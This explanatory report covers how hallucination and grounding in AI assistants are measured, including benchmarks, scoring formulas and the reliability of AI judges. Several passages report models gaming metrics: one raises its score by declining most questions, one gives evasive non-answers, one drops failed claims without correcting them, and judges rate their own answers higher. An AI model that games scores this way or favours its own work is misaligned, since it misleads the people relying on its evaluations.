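*HalluHard* addresses the snippet problem by having its judge read sources in full. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims throughout. For the first three subjects, the judge takes up to five claims from each reply. It runs up to five rounds of searches per claim, stopping when it has enough evidence, and can open web pages and PDF files. It then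 checks whether the cited source exists and is correctly described, and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. For programming, the judge looks through the whole reply for software packages and functions that don't exist.

In one of the paper's examples, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only that the reference was real would have accepted the claim.

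Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. The figures below are hallucination rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
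| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search helped a lot on average, but it made no real difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases or to Claude on programming. It reduced invented references much more than invented content. On the research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think the second rate fell less partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could find but not open. Builders of knowledge assistants can avoid that obstacle by giving the model the full text.

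Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, so single-question tests may miss some of the errors that users would see.

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim without support, so a true claim attached to the wrong paper counts as one. Claude's 30.2% is therefore not the share of its claims that were false. The researchers also deliberately asked about obscure topics. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the figures are more useful for showing where web search helps than for predicting how a current assistant will do.

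In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often when asked about a made-up artwork or research paper than about a real but obscure one. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to encourage a guess. A reference set that tests abstention only with made-up items may therefore make an assistant look more cautious than it is.

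### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, takes its questions from public life. For ten weeks, the charity asked leading AI models the same 22 questions every day. Some were simple factual queries, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff wrote a benchmark answer for each question and annotated the chatbots' repeated responses by hand, using five criteria:

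- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.
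- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. They varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases their answers were plainly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

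Several chatbots also gave one nation's rule as if it applied throughout the UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, found a similar error when it tested models on questions about public services. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. Testers can easily miss this kind of error if the people who wrote the reference set were thinking of England, because the English answer will match it.

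Full Fact asked every question daily for ten weeks, which reveals inconsistency that a single run would miss. If an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a test on either day alone is misleading. The daily runs produce about 1,540 answers per model, which is plenty for studying consistency, but they cover only 22 subjects, so they can't give a general error rate.

The choice of subjects matters too. In an earlier trial, which Full Fact (2026) reported in August, the charity asked models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models made dozens of major errors, according to its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The October results look more reassuring, but they don't show that chatbots improved, because the questions were different.

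### How a faulty set changes the score

To compare the effects of each fault, we can imagine a reference set of 200 questions, ten of which have a fault, and an assistant whose true accuracy is 90%, or 180 correct answers.

| Fault in the ten questions | What happens | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer is wrong | The assistant answers correctly and fails | 85% |
| The reference answer is out of date | The assistant repeats the old answer and passes | 95% |
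| A second correct answer is missing from the key | The assistant gives that answer and fails | 85% |
| The key omits an important condition | The assistant omits it too and passes | 95% |
| Experts dispute the answer | The result depends on whose view the key adopts | Can move by up to 5 points |
| The answers leaked into the model's training data | The assistant passes ten questions that it would otherwise have failed | 95%, against 90% on new questions |

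Wrong answers in the reference set limit how high an accurate assistant can score. If 10 of 200 reference answers are wrong, an assistant that is always right scores 95%, and a company that requires at least 96% will reject it.

Out-of-date answers in the answer key are more dangerous because they can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second assistant gives the same answers as the one in the table, except that it gives the current rule for the ten outdated questions. Its true accuracy is 95%, but it scores 90%, while the worse assistant scores 95%. This reversal is likely whenever a team writes its answer key from the documents the assistant searches, since both will contain the same old rules.

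If a reference set's questions leak into a model's training data, the score measures the model's memory of the test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites work in which a fairly small model matched GPT-4's benchmark scores after training on reworded versions of the questions. The usual checks for leaks missed questions that had been reworded or translated. Google keeps half of the FACTS Parametric questions private to guard against leaks. A company's own questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data, but if developers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes them, its score on those questions will rise faster than its accuracy on new ones.

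### Building a set from an organisation's own documents

Public benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but the company needs its own documents and its own users' questions to find out how often its assistant is wrong.

The best starting point for a reference set is a random sample of real questions from search logs, help-desk emails or a pilot. The team should remove personal details but keep vague and badly spelled questions, and it should not filter for difficulty. If wrong answers to some rare questions could do serious harm, the team can add more of those questions, but it should report their results separately so that the main score still reflects ordinary use.

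Some real questions can't be answered until the user gives more information. ODI describes a model that told a small charity to follow the standard tax-return deadline without asking for the charity's legal form, which determines what return it has to file and when. The right reference answer in this case is a request for the legal form. When the documents don't cover a question, the right answer is for the assistant to say so.

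Longer answers need more than a single reference sentence. For the image questions in the FACTS Leaderboard, Cheng and colleagues had people list the facts relevant to each question and mark which were essential. A response passes if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list. The same format suits a company assistant. An entry for the travel-policy question might look like this:

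| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as asked | "how do i get my food money back for france" |
| Situation | Employee based in Britain, returning on 1 March |
| Essential facts | Up to £70 a day; keep receipts; send the claim to the finance team by 31 March |
| Optional fact | The limit was £60 until last month |
| Authority | Head of finance |
| Answer correct as of | 20 February |
| Checked by | A payroll officer, who answered separately |
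| Review | When the policy changes, or after six months |

The person responsible for the rule should write the essential facts from the rule itself, not from the page the assistant searches, which would have put £60 in the entry. A second person who knows the subject should answer the question without seeing the first answer, and the two should then compare answers. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous, the rule may be unclear, or one of them may be out of date, and the team should check for these problems before blaming the assistant. If the disagreement is a real dispute, the entry can require the assistant to report both positions, or the team can leave the question out of the score and say so.

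Teams that need more questions can also generate documents. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, starts with a database of invented facts, such as landlords, tenants and rents, and uses templates to turn them into leases. The answers are known in advance, even for a question that requires adding up rents from many leases, and a new set takes so little effort to make that it hardly matters if one leaks. His tests of 33 models showed that a model can be good at finding facts in the documents and still make up facts that aren't there. Generated leases are much tidier than a real shared drive, so Roig treats success on them as necessary but not sufficient.

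The team should withhold some of its real questions from the developers and replace them from time to time. It also needs to link each entry to the rule it depends on. If the finance team had kept these links for the meal limit, raising the limit to £70 would have led it to every reference answer that still gave £60, and probably to the page in the travel policy too.

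## From judged claims to one score

After a judge or a human marker decides which claims pass, someone has to combine the verdicts into one score. The choice of method can change that score by 30 points or more, even if the verdicts stay the same.

If an assistant answers 100 questions with 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are ungrounded, a score that counts claims is 98%. If the score counts whole answers, and one ungrounded claim fails an answer, as in FACTS Grounding, the result depends on where the 40 claims fall. The score is 60% if 40 answers contain one each, and 98% if two answers contain them all.

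### Scoring claims and scoring whole answers

If each claim passes with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims is free of errors with probability pⁿ. For 20 claims at 98% each, this probability is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the answers contain at least one error. A team that wants 95% of its 20-claim answers to be free of errors needs p = 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%, which allows roughly one bad claim in 390.

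| Claims per answer | Error-free answers, at 98% per claim | Rate per claim needed for 95% error-free answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 45% | 99.9% |

Real errors are rarely independent. When the search returns the wrong page, several claims in the same answer tend to go wrong together. Suppose this happens for 5% of questions and 30% of the claims in those answers fail. For the overall rate to stay at 98%, only about 0.5% of the claims in the other answers can fail, and about 85% of all answers then have no errors, compared with 67% when errors are independent. Clustering improves the answer-level score for a given claim-level score, but it makes the bad answers worse. An answer written from the wrong page has six faulty claims on average, whereas a failed answer in the independent case usually has one. A team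 can't work out one score from the other without knowing how the errors cluster, so it has to count both.

There are two ways to compute a claim-level score. Suppose one answer has 30 claims, three of them wrong, and another has two claims, one of them wrong. Pooling the claims gives 28 correct out of 32, or 87.5%. Scoring each answer separately and averaging the results gives 70%. Pooling gives long answers more weight, which matters if the assistant is wordy on easy subjects and brief on hard ones.

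A claim-level score also goes up when an answer includes safe claims that are irrelevant to the question. The usual claim-checking tools, including FActScore and SAFE, give credit for any supported claim, relevant or not. If eight of an answer's ten claims are grounded, adding ten easy ones raises its score from 80% to 90% without fixing the two ungrounded ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found this effect when they re-ran five methods of training models to be more factual. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered the scores of the methods that produced long answers by 4 to 15 points.

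Researchers have chosen opposite rules for scoring answers that make no claims. Amatya and colleagues give such an answer zero. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which studies systems that delete doubtful claims before the user sees them, counts an answer as fully supported if every remaining claim is supported or, by convention, if no claims remain. That is reasonable for a guarantee against unsupported claims, but an assistant that deleted every claim would score 100%.

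### What the error rate is a share of

The denominator causes at least as much confusion when each answer gets a single verdict. The best-known example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory and are told to decline unless they are confident. A judge puts each answer into one of four groups. For a question about the energy content of coke (the fuel made from coal), where the right answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not sure" counts as not attempted.

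With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the main score, the Omniscience Index, is:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, so guessing is worthwhile only for a model that is more likely to be right than wrong. Declining to answer doesn't change the score, so a model that declined every question would score 0. That would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the test came out in 2025.

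The hallucination rate uses a different denominator:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer on the rest, so it describes what the model does when it doesn't know.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and an index (now called the net score) of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable got about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to give a correct answer on 21%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is 12/21, or about 57%. This doesn't mean that 57% of its answers are made up, since the rate is nearly five times the percentage of all questions it got wrong.

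The same arithmetic works for the models in Artificial Analysis' October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It gives Claude Opus 5.5's net score (48) and hallucination rate (50%) but not its accuracy, which can be calculated from the other two. If N is the net score and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, accuracy is (N + H) / (1 + H), or about 65% for Opus.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, high setting | Gemini 4 Argon, high setting |
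|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Incorrect | 12% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 9% | 17% | 37% | 50% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Incorrect, as a share of answers that were either correct or incorrect | 13% | 21% | 7% | 4% |

(The published figures are whole numbers, so the derived ones may be off by a point or so, and Fable's hallucination rate by a few points.)

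Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gave fewer wrong answers. It answered more questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to a slightly larger share of the rest instead of declining to answer. A company that chose the model with the lower hallucination rate would pick Opus, which misinforms users more often.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, also has a 4% hallucination rate, which the press has misread. Out of every 100 questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about four and a partial answer or none to the other 96. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) instead reports that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. Voss also reports that Carbon is among the models with at least 45% of their answers correct. If so, it failed to answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, and wrong answers made up no more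 than about 2.3% of the total. The 4.2% figure therefore overstates how often Carbon was wrong, and it doesn't show how often Carbon gave a partial answer or none.

Specialist publications make the same mistake. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so by that definition correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The rate should be a share of the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly. Incorrect answers are then about 40% of all questions, and the net score is 54 minus 40, or about 14, close to the published 13.

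A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate on the December page, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. These models most likely declined to answer almost everything they didn't know, which would be good behavior, but they probably didn't know very much.

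### Declining and evading

Whether declining should count against an assistant depends on whether it could have answered. In Google's FACTS tests, counting declined questions can change which model ranks higher. On the memory test, Cheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 57.0% for OpenAI's o3 and 55.7% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 leads by 64.3% to 58.2% on the questions each model attempted. On the search test, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 69.8%. But Claude declined far more often, and it answered about 8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 12% for Gemini. Users who can easily look elsewhere for an answer might be better off with Claude.

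When a metric scores only the attempted questions, a model's score can rise because it refuses more often. Amatya and colleagues re-tested a model trained with a method called KnowRL, whose published score on SimpleQA had risen from 1.92 to 4.56. They found a larger rise, from 2.00 to 5.71, but also found that the trained model declined most of the questions. The metric excludes refusals, so the additional refusals raised the score.

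An assistant can also avoid a question without openly declining it. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." An annual report would support that claim, but the reply is useless. Jacovi and colleagues give this example to explain the disqualification rule in FACTS Grounding. The judges decide both whether an answer is grounded and whether it addresses the user's request well enough to be eligible. An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate even if every word is grounded. It stays in the denominator, so evasion lowers the score.

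In the first version of the test, an answer was disqualified only if all three judges agreed, which limited the rule to the worst cases. The rule still lowered scores by 1% to 5% and changed which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 85.8% without the rule and 82.9% with it, while an experimental release of Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 85.6% to 83.6% and took the lead.

A company can copy the rule, but should apply it only to questions that its documents can answer. In FACTS, the model can fulfil every request from the document, so avoiding one is always a failure. Staff also ask their company's assistant about things that its documents don't cover, and the assistant should then say so. Disqualifying that reply would encourage developers to build an assistant that guesses. The company therefore needs to label each test question to show whether the documents contain the answer, and report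 the results for the two groups separately.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

The disqualification rule catches an answer that says almost nothing, but not one that gives half of what the user needed, so testers also need to measure coverage. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures both precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. It combines them in an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

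Recall requires a list of the relevant facts, and for most questions nobody has a complete one. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, June 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1, where the timing data are so thorough that a program can list the facts behind a decision. For a driver's tyre strategy, these are the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyres fitted and the finishing position. Models from five companies received the data and explained the decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Another model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the data.

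| Model and language | Precision | Coverage | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5, Portuguese | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models but the lowest F1 score, because it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision and the highest F1 score. Grok's precision was only a thousandth of a point above GPT-5.5's, so its first place in precision means little, but the gap in coverage between Grok and Claude is much too large to dismiss.

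Grok did much better in English, where it covered 0.84 of the facts and ranked first by F1 score, although a content filter on the hosting platform had blocked about a third of its English test cases, which makes that comparison less even. Grok's precision was nearly the same in both languages. A company that tested only precision would have missed that its Portuguese users were getting about half as much of the relevant information.

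When Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. In a second test, on weather forecasts, the most precise model was again not the most complete.

The measurement also has weaknesses. Santillana found that the extractor missed claims of a type it wasn't set up to find. One explanation credited a swing in the championship to a driver who did not appear in the data provided, and it still got a perfect precision score. At one point, failed requests to the extracting model were also counted as zero coverage, which briefly reversed a ranking. A sudden drop in coverage may therefore come from a fault in the scoring.

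Without a complete list, researchers have to estimate how many facts a good answer should contain. A common method fixes a number K and treats recall as complete once an answer has K supported claims. Suppose 10 of an answer's 12 claims are supported. With K = 10, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.91. With K = 20, recall is 0.5 and the F1 score is 0.63. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of estimate affected the results more than any of the training methods did. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids the estimate by reporting precision and the count of supported claims.

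For a company's own test, the list of essential facts in each reference entry is a better basis for the score, because it doesn't reward an assistant for giving ten supported facts but leaving out an essential one, such as a deadline.

The F1 score is a poor choice for a minimum because two assistants can get the same score when a hospital, for example, would not consider them equally good. An assistant with precision of 0.95 and coverage of 0.60 has the same F1 score as one with precision of 0.60 and coverage of 0.95, but the first leaves out a lot of information, while two-fifths of the second's claims are unsupported.

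### More passes, fewer verified claims

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) shows how a pass rate can mislead even when the checking is completely mechanical. In this study, a conventional program worked out the best set of credit cards for a customer, and a language model had to explain the choice and list its claims in a fixed format. A checker then tested whether the evidence cited for each claim existed and was of the right kind, and whether the names and numbers were on approved lists.

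GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of explanations with the full evidence and another with only a short summary.

| | Full evidence | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that passed | 19.7% | 26.1% |
| Verified claims per answer | 1.60 | 1.29 |

The version with less evidence had the higher pass rate, apparently because it made fewer claims. Dividing the second row by the first gives about eight claims per answer with the full evidence and about five with the summary. Gupta explains that the shorter explanations mentioned fewer names and numbers and so had fewer chances to fail. But the customer also received fewer verified claims.

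The same thing happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a chance to repair its failed claims. Its pass rate rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but its verified claims fell from 7.15 to 6.67 per answer because it dropped some claims instead of correcting them. Both figures rose for GPT-4o-mini.

These pass rates are much lower than the share of claims a reader would accept, because the checker compares numbers character by character and rejects 2400.0 if the approved list has 2400.00. The number of verified claims also measures usefulness imperfectly, because a model can raise it by splitting one fact into three. The comparison still strongly supports Gupta's decision, made before the experiment, to treat the pass rate and the number of verified claims as equally important results.

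Both are especially necessary for a system that removes failed claims before anyone reads the answer, as VERITYGATE does. Every claim the user sees has passed, so the pass rate of the finished answers is always 100%, and only a measure of coverage can show whether the filter removed information the user needed. In the travel-policy example, if the filter removed a badly worded sentence about the 30-day deadline, the answer would contain no failed claims, but the employee might miss the deadline.

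### The numbers a minimum score needs

Suppose a company tests its assistant on 500 questions, 400 that its documents answer and 100 that they don't. On the first 400, the assistant gives 320 complete and correct answers, 40 that are correct but omit something essential, and 20 wrong ones, and it declines the other 20. On the remaining 100 it declines 70 and answers 30 anyway. (Some of those 30 may be true, and whether they deserve credit is a question for later sections. Here they count as failures.)

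The company could truthfully report that its assistant handled 78% of the questions properly, counting the 70 correct refusals, or that it gave bad answers to 10%. The assistant's hallucination rate under the AA-Omniscience formula would be 45%, with those refusals counted as correct. It would therefore meet a requirement of "no more than 10% hallucinations" if the rate were calculated as a share of all questions, but fail under the AA-Omniscience formula.

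The claim figures below assume that each of the 410 answers contains 12 claims, and that three claims fail in each of the 50 bad answers and none fail in the others. The coverage figure assumes that each answerable question has three essential facts, that the incomplete answers cover one of them, and that the wrong answers cover none.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Answerable questions: complete, incomplete, wrong, declined | 320, 40, 20, 20 |
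| Unanswerable questions: declined, answered anyway | 70, 30 |
| Claims that pass, with the average number per answer | 97%, 12 |
| Answers with no failed claim | 88% |
| Essential facts covered, including declined questions | 83% |

The first two rows matter most and should be counts, because readers can calculate any answer-level rate from counts but can't recover the counts from a single rate. The claim-level rate helps developers find faults, and the share of answers with no failed claim is closer to what users experience. Coverage has to include declined questions, or the assistant could raise its coverage by declining the hard ones.

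A minimum score should therefore combine at least two limits on the same test: a maximum for wrong answers as a share of all questions, and a minimum for coverage of the questions that the documents can answer. An assistant that declines every question meets the first limit but fails the second. Guessing freely may be enough to meet the second, but any wrong answers count toward the first.

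## How reliable the automated judge is

Both limits depend on verdicts about individual answers, and in all but the smallest tests an automated judge gives most of them. These judges make enough mistakes to push a score 15 points too high or too low.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, testers have people label a sample of answers as grounded or ungrounded, then run the judge on the same sample. Two rates describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of grounded answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of ungrounded answers that it catches. (Some papers treat a fault as the thing to detect, as a doctor would treat a disease, and so use the two words the other way round.)

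Testers need both rates because a useless judge can still have high overall accuracy. If 79% of the answers in a sample are grounded, a judge that passes every answer is 79% accurate but never catches a fault. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found the reverse problem in two of the automatic measures they tested, which labelled every answer in some datasets as hallucinated. Most of those answers were hallucinated, so the two measures appeared to agree with much better ones. GPT-4 as a judge gave the best results overall.

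### The judges behind FACTS Grounding

The second version of FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers keep to a supplied document, averages the verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cheng and colleagues chose these two models by comparing several models and two prompts on 320 answers that people had rated. They published only percentages, but the counts can be worked out.

GPT-5 with the revised prompt passed 183 of the 252 grounded answers, a recall of 72.62%. It also passed 22 of the 68 ungrounded answers and caught the other 46. Of the 205 answers it passed, 183 were grounded, a precision of 89.27%. Overall, 229 of its 320 verdicts were correct, an accuracy of 71.56%.

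| | GPT-5 passed | GPT-5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded (252) | 183 | 69 |
| Ungrounded (68) | 22 | 46 |

GPT-5 passes about 73% of grounded answers and fails about 68% of ungrounded ones. Human raters judged 69 of the 115 answers it failed to be grounded, so a developer reviewing the failures would find nothing to fix in most of them.

The same calculation works for the other judges. The first version of the test used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges.

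| Judge | Prompt | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers caught | Share of all 320 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 99% | 15% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 88% | 29% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 79% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 93% | 28% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | Revised | 73% | 68% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Revised | 83% | 49% | 77% |

The human raters passed 79% of the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the combinations tested, 81%, but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall pass rate was within two points of the human raters', but it passed 79% of the grounded answers and 72% of the ungrounded ones, so its verdicts barely distinguish the two. An overall score close to the human one is therefore not enough to validate a judge.

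The two GPT-5 rows show how much the judge's verdicts depend on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues describe the revised prompt as only slightly modified, yet GPT-5 passed 64% of answers with it, down from 88%. Jacovi and colleagues saw a similar effect on a different set of about 400 answers when they chose prompts for the first version. GPT-4o caught about 6% of the ungrounded answers when asked for one verdict on the whole answer, and 68% when it had to label each sentence and quote the evidence. Adding a double-check raised that to 82%, but GPT-4o then wrongly failed 39% of the grounded answers.

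On the 320 human-rated answers, the first version's three judges pass 86% on average and the second version's two pass 70%. We would therefore expect the change of judges alone to lower scores by about 15 points, and published scores fell by about that much. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a score listing that cites the first version's paper, gives 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second version, which uses the same questions, Flash scores 69.9% and Pro scores 74.2%. This comparison is rough, because the higher figures are self-reported, LLM Stats marks none of them as verified, and the preview may differ from the final release.

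### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Medical screening has the same problem, since a test that misses some cases and raises some false alarms gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. The answers that a judge passes are a mixture of grounded answers it was right to pass and ungrounded ones it missed:

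observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose GPT-5, with the revised prompt, passes 70% of an assistant's answers. Its sensitivity is 0.726 and its specificity 0.676, so the true share of grounded answers is (0.70 + 0.676 − 1) / (0.726 + 0.676 − 1), or about 93%. A perfectly grounded assistant would score only about 73% with this judge, because the judge wrongly fails the other 27%, so a company that required 80% would reject even that assistant. An assistant with no grounded answers would still score 32%. Because these two scores are only about 40 points apart, each point of observed score corresponds to about two and a half points of true groundedness.

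The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of both human labels and test answers. If GPT-5 passed 700 of 1,000 new answers, the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 100%. Running the judge on a million answers would raise the lower end only to about 81%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 320 human labels.

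The team could instead ignore the judge and have people label 320 of the new assistant's own answers. If 93% were grounded, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, assuming the judge can score unlimited answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for it to have any advantage. For an assistant whose true groundedness rate is 95%, both must be about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to have an advantage, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

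The correction is useful mainly when a team can reuse its labels. People label one set of answers, and the judge then scores every later version of the assistant at almost no cost. But this works only if the judge's error rate is the same on the new answers as on the old ones.

### Why error rates may not carry over

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's chance of passing an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. Under that assumption, the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes. But some faults are harder to catch than others. In the travel-policy example, a judge would easily catch a claim that expenses go to the line manager, but might well miss "you get £60 a day" where the policy allows *up to* £60. A better assistant may stop making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones. The judge would then catch a smaller share of its faults, and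 the corrected score would overstate the improvement.

The FACTS judges caught a much smaller share of the ungrounded answers in a later set of 320 answers than in an earlier set of about 400. GPT-4o's share fell from 68% to 29%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 55% to 28% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 44% to 15%. The prompts may not have matched exactly, but the drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

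Some leaderboard scores are also hard to reconcile with the validation rates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pass, on average, about 42% of the ungrounded answers in the 320-answer validation set, so even a model that never gave a grounded answer should score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Disqualifying evasive answers lowers scores a little, and the 42% is based on only 68 ungrounded answers. But o4-mini surely gave some grounded answers, so the judges were probably stricter with it than with the models in the validation set. The validation rates also imply that a perfect model would score about 78%. The top score of 76.17% in March 2026 might therefore be close to perfect, or the judges might be lenient with that model. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

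Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam questions with known answers to measure how a judge's accuracy varies with the model it judges. The measure was Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-5's J on the FACTS answers is 0.40. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging one small model, Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when judging another, Gemma 3. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The correction also divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, although this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

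*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and assumed that the same rates held for 65,704 pairs, which it lists as a limitation. The judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, so a modest change in its error rates would distort the results less than it would with the FACTS judges.

When a judge reports no faults, the correction formula returns zero or a negative number however many faults there are, so only human labels can show the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the fault patterns in working transaction assistants and reported a fault rate of 0% for one batch.

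A safer method is to label a random sample of each system's own answers and use it to adjust the judge's score. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 2,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and pass 91%, while the judge passes 69% of the same 200. The judge is 22 points too strict on the sample, so the estimated pass rate for all 2,000 answers is 70% plus 22 points, or 92%. This is the basic idea behind prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version stayed reliable where the shared correction failed. The method needs new labels for every system, but a company about to release an assistant has only one or two systems.

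### Judges that mark their own answers

A company may well use the same model to write answers and to judge them. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, which is why FACTS uses judges from more than one company.

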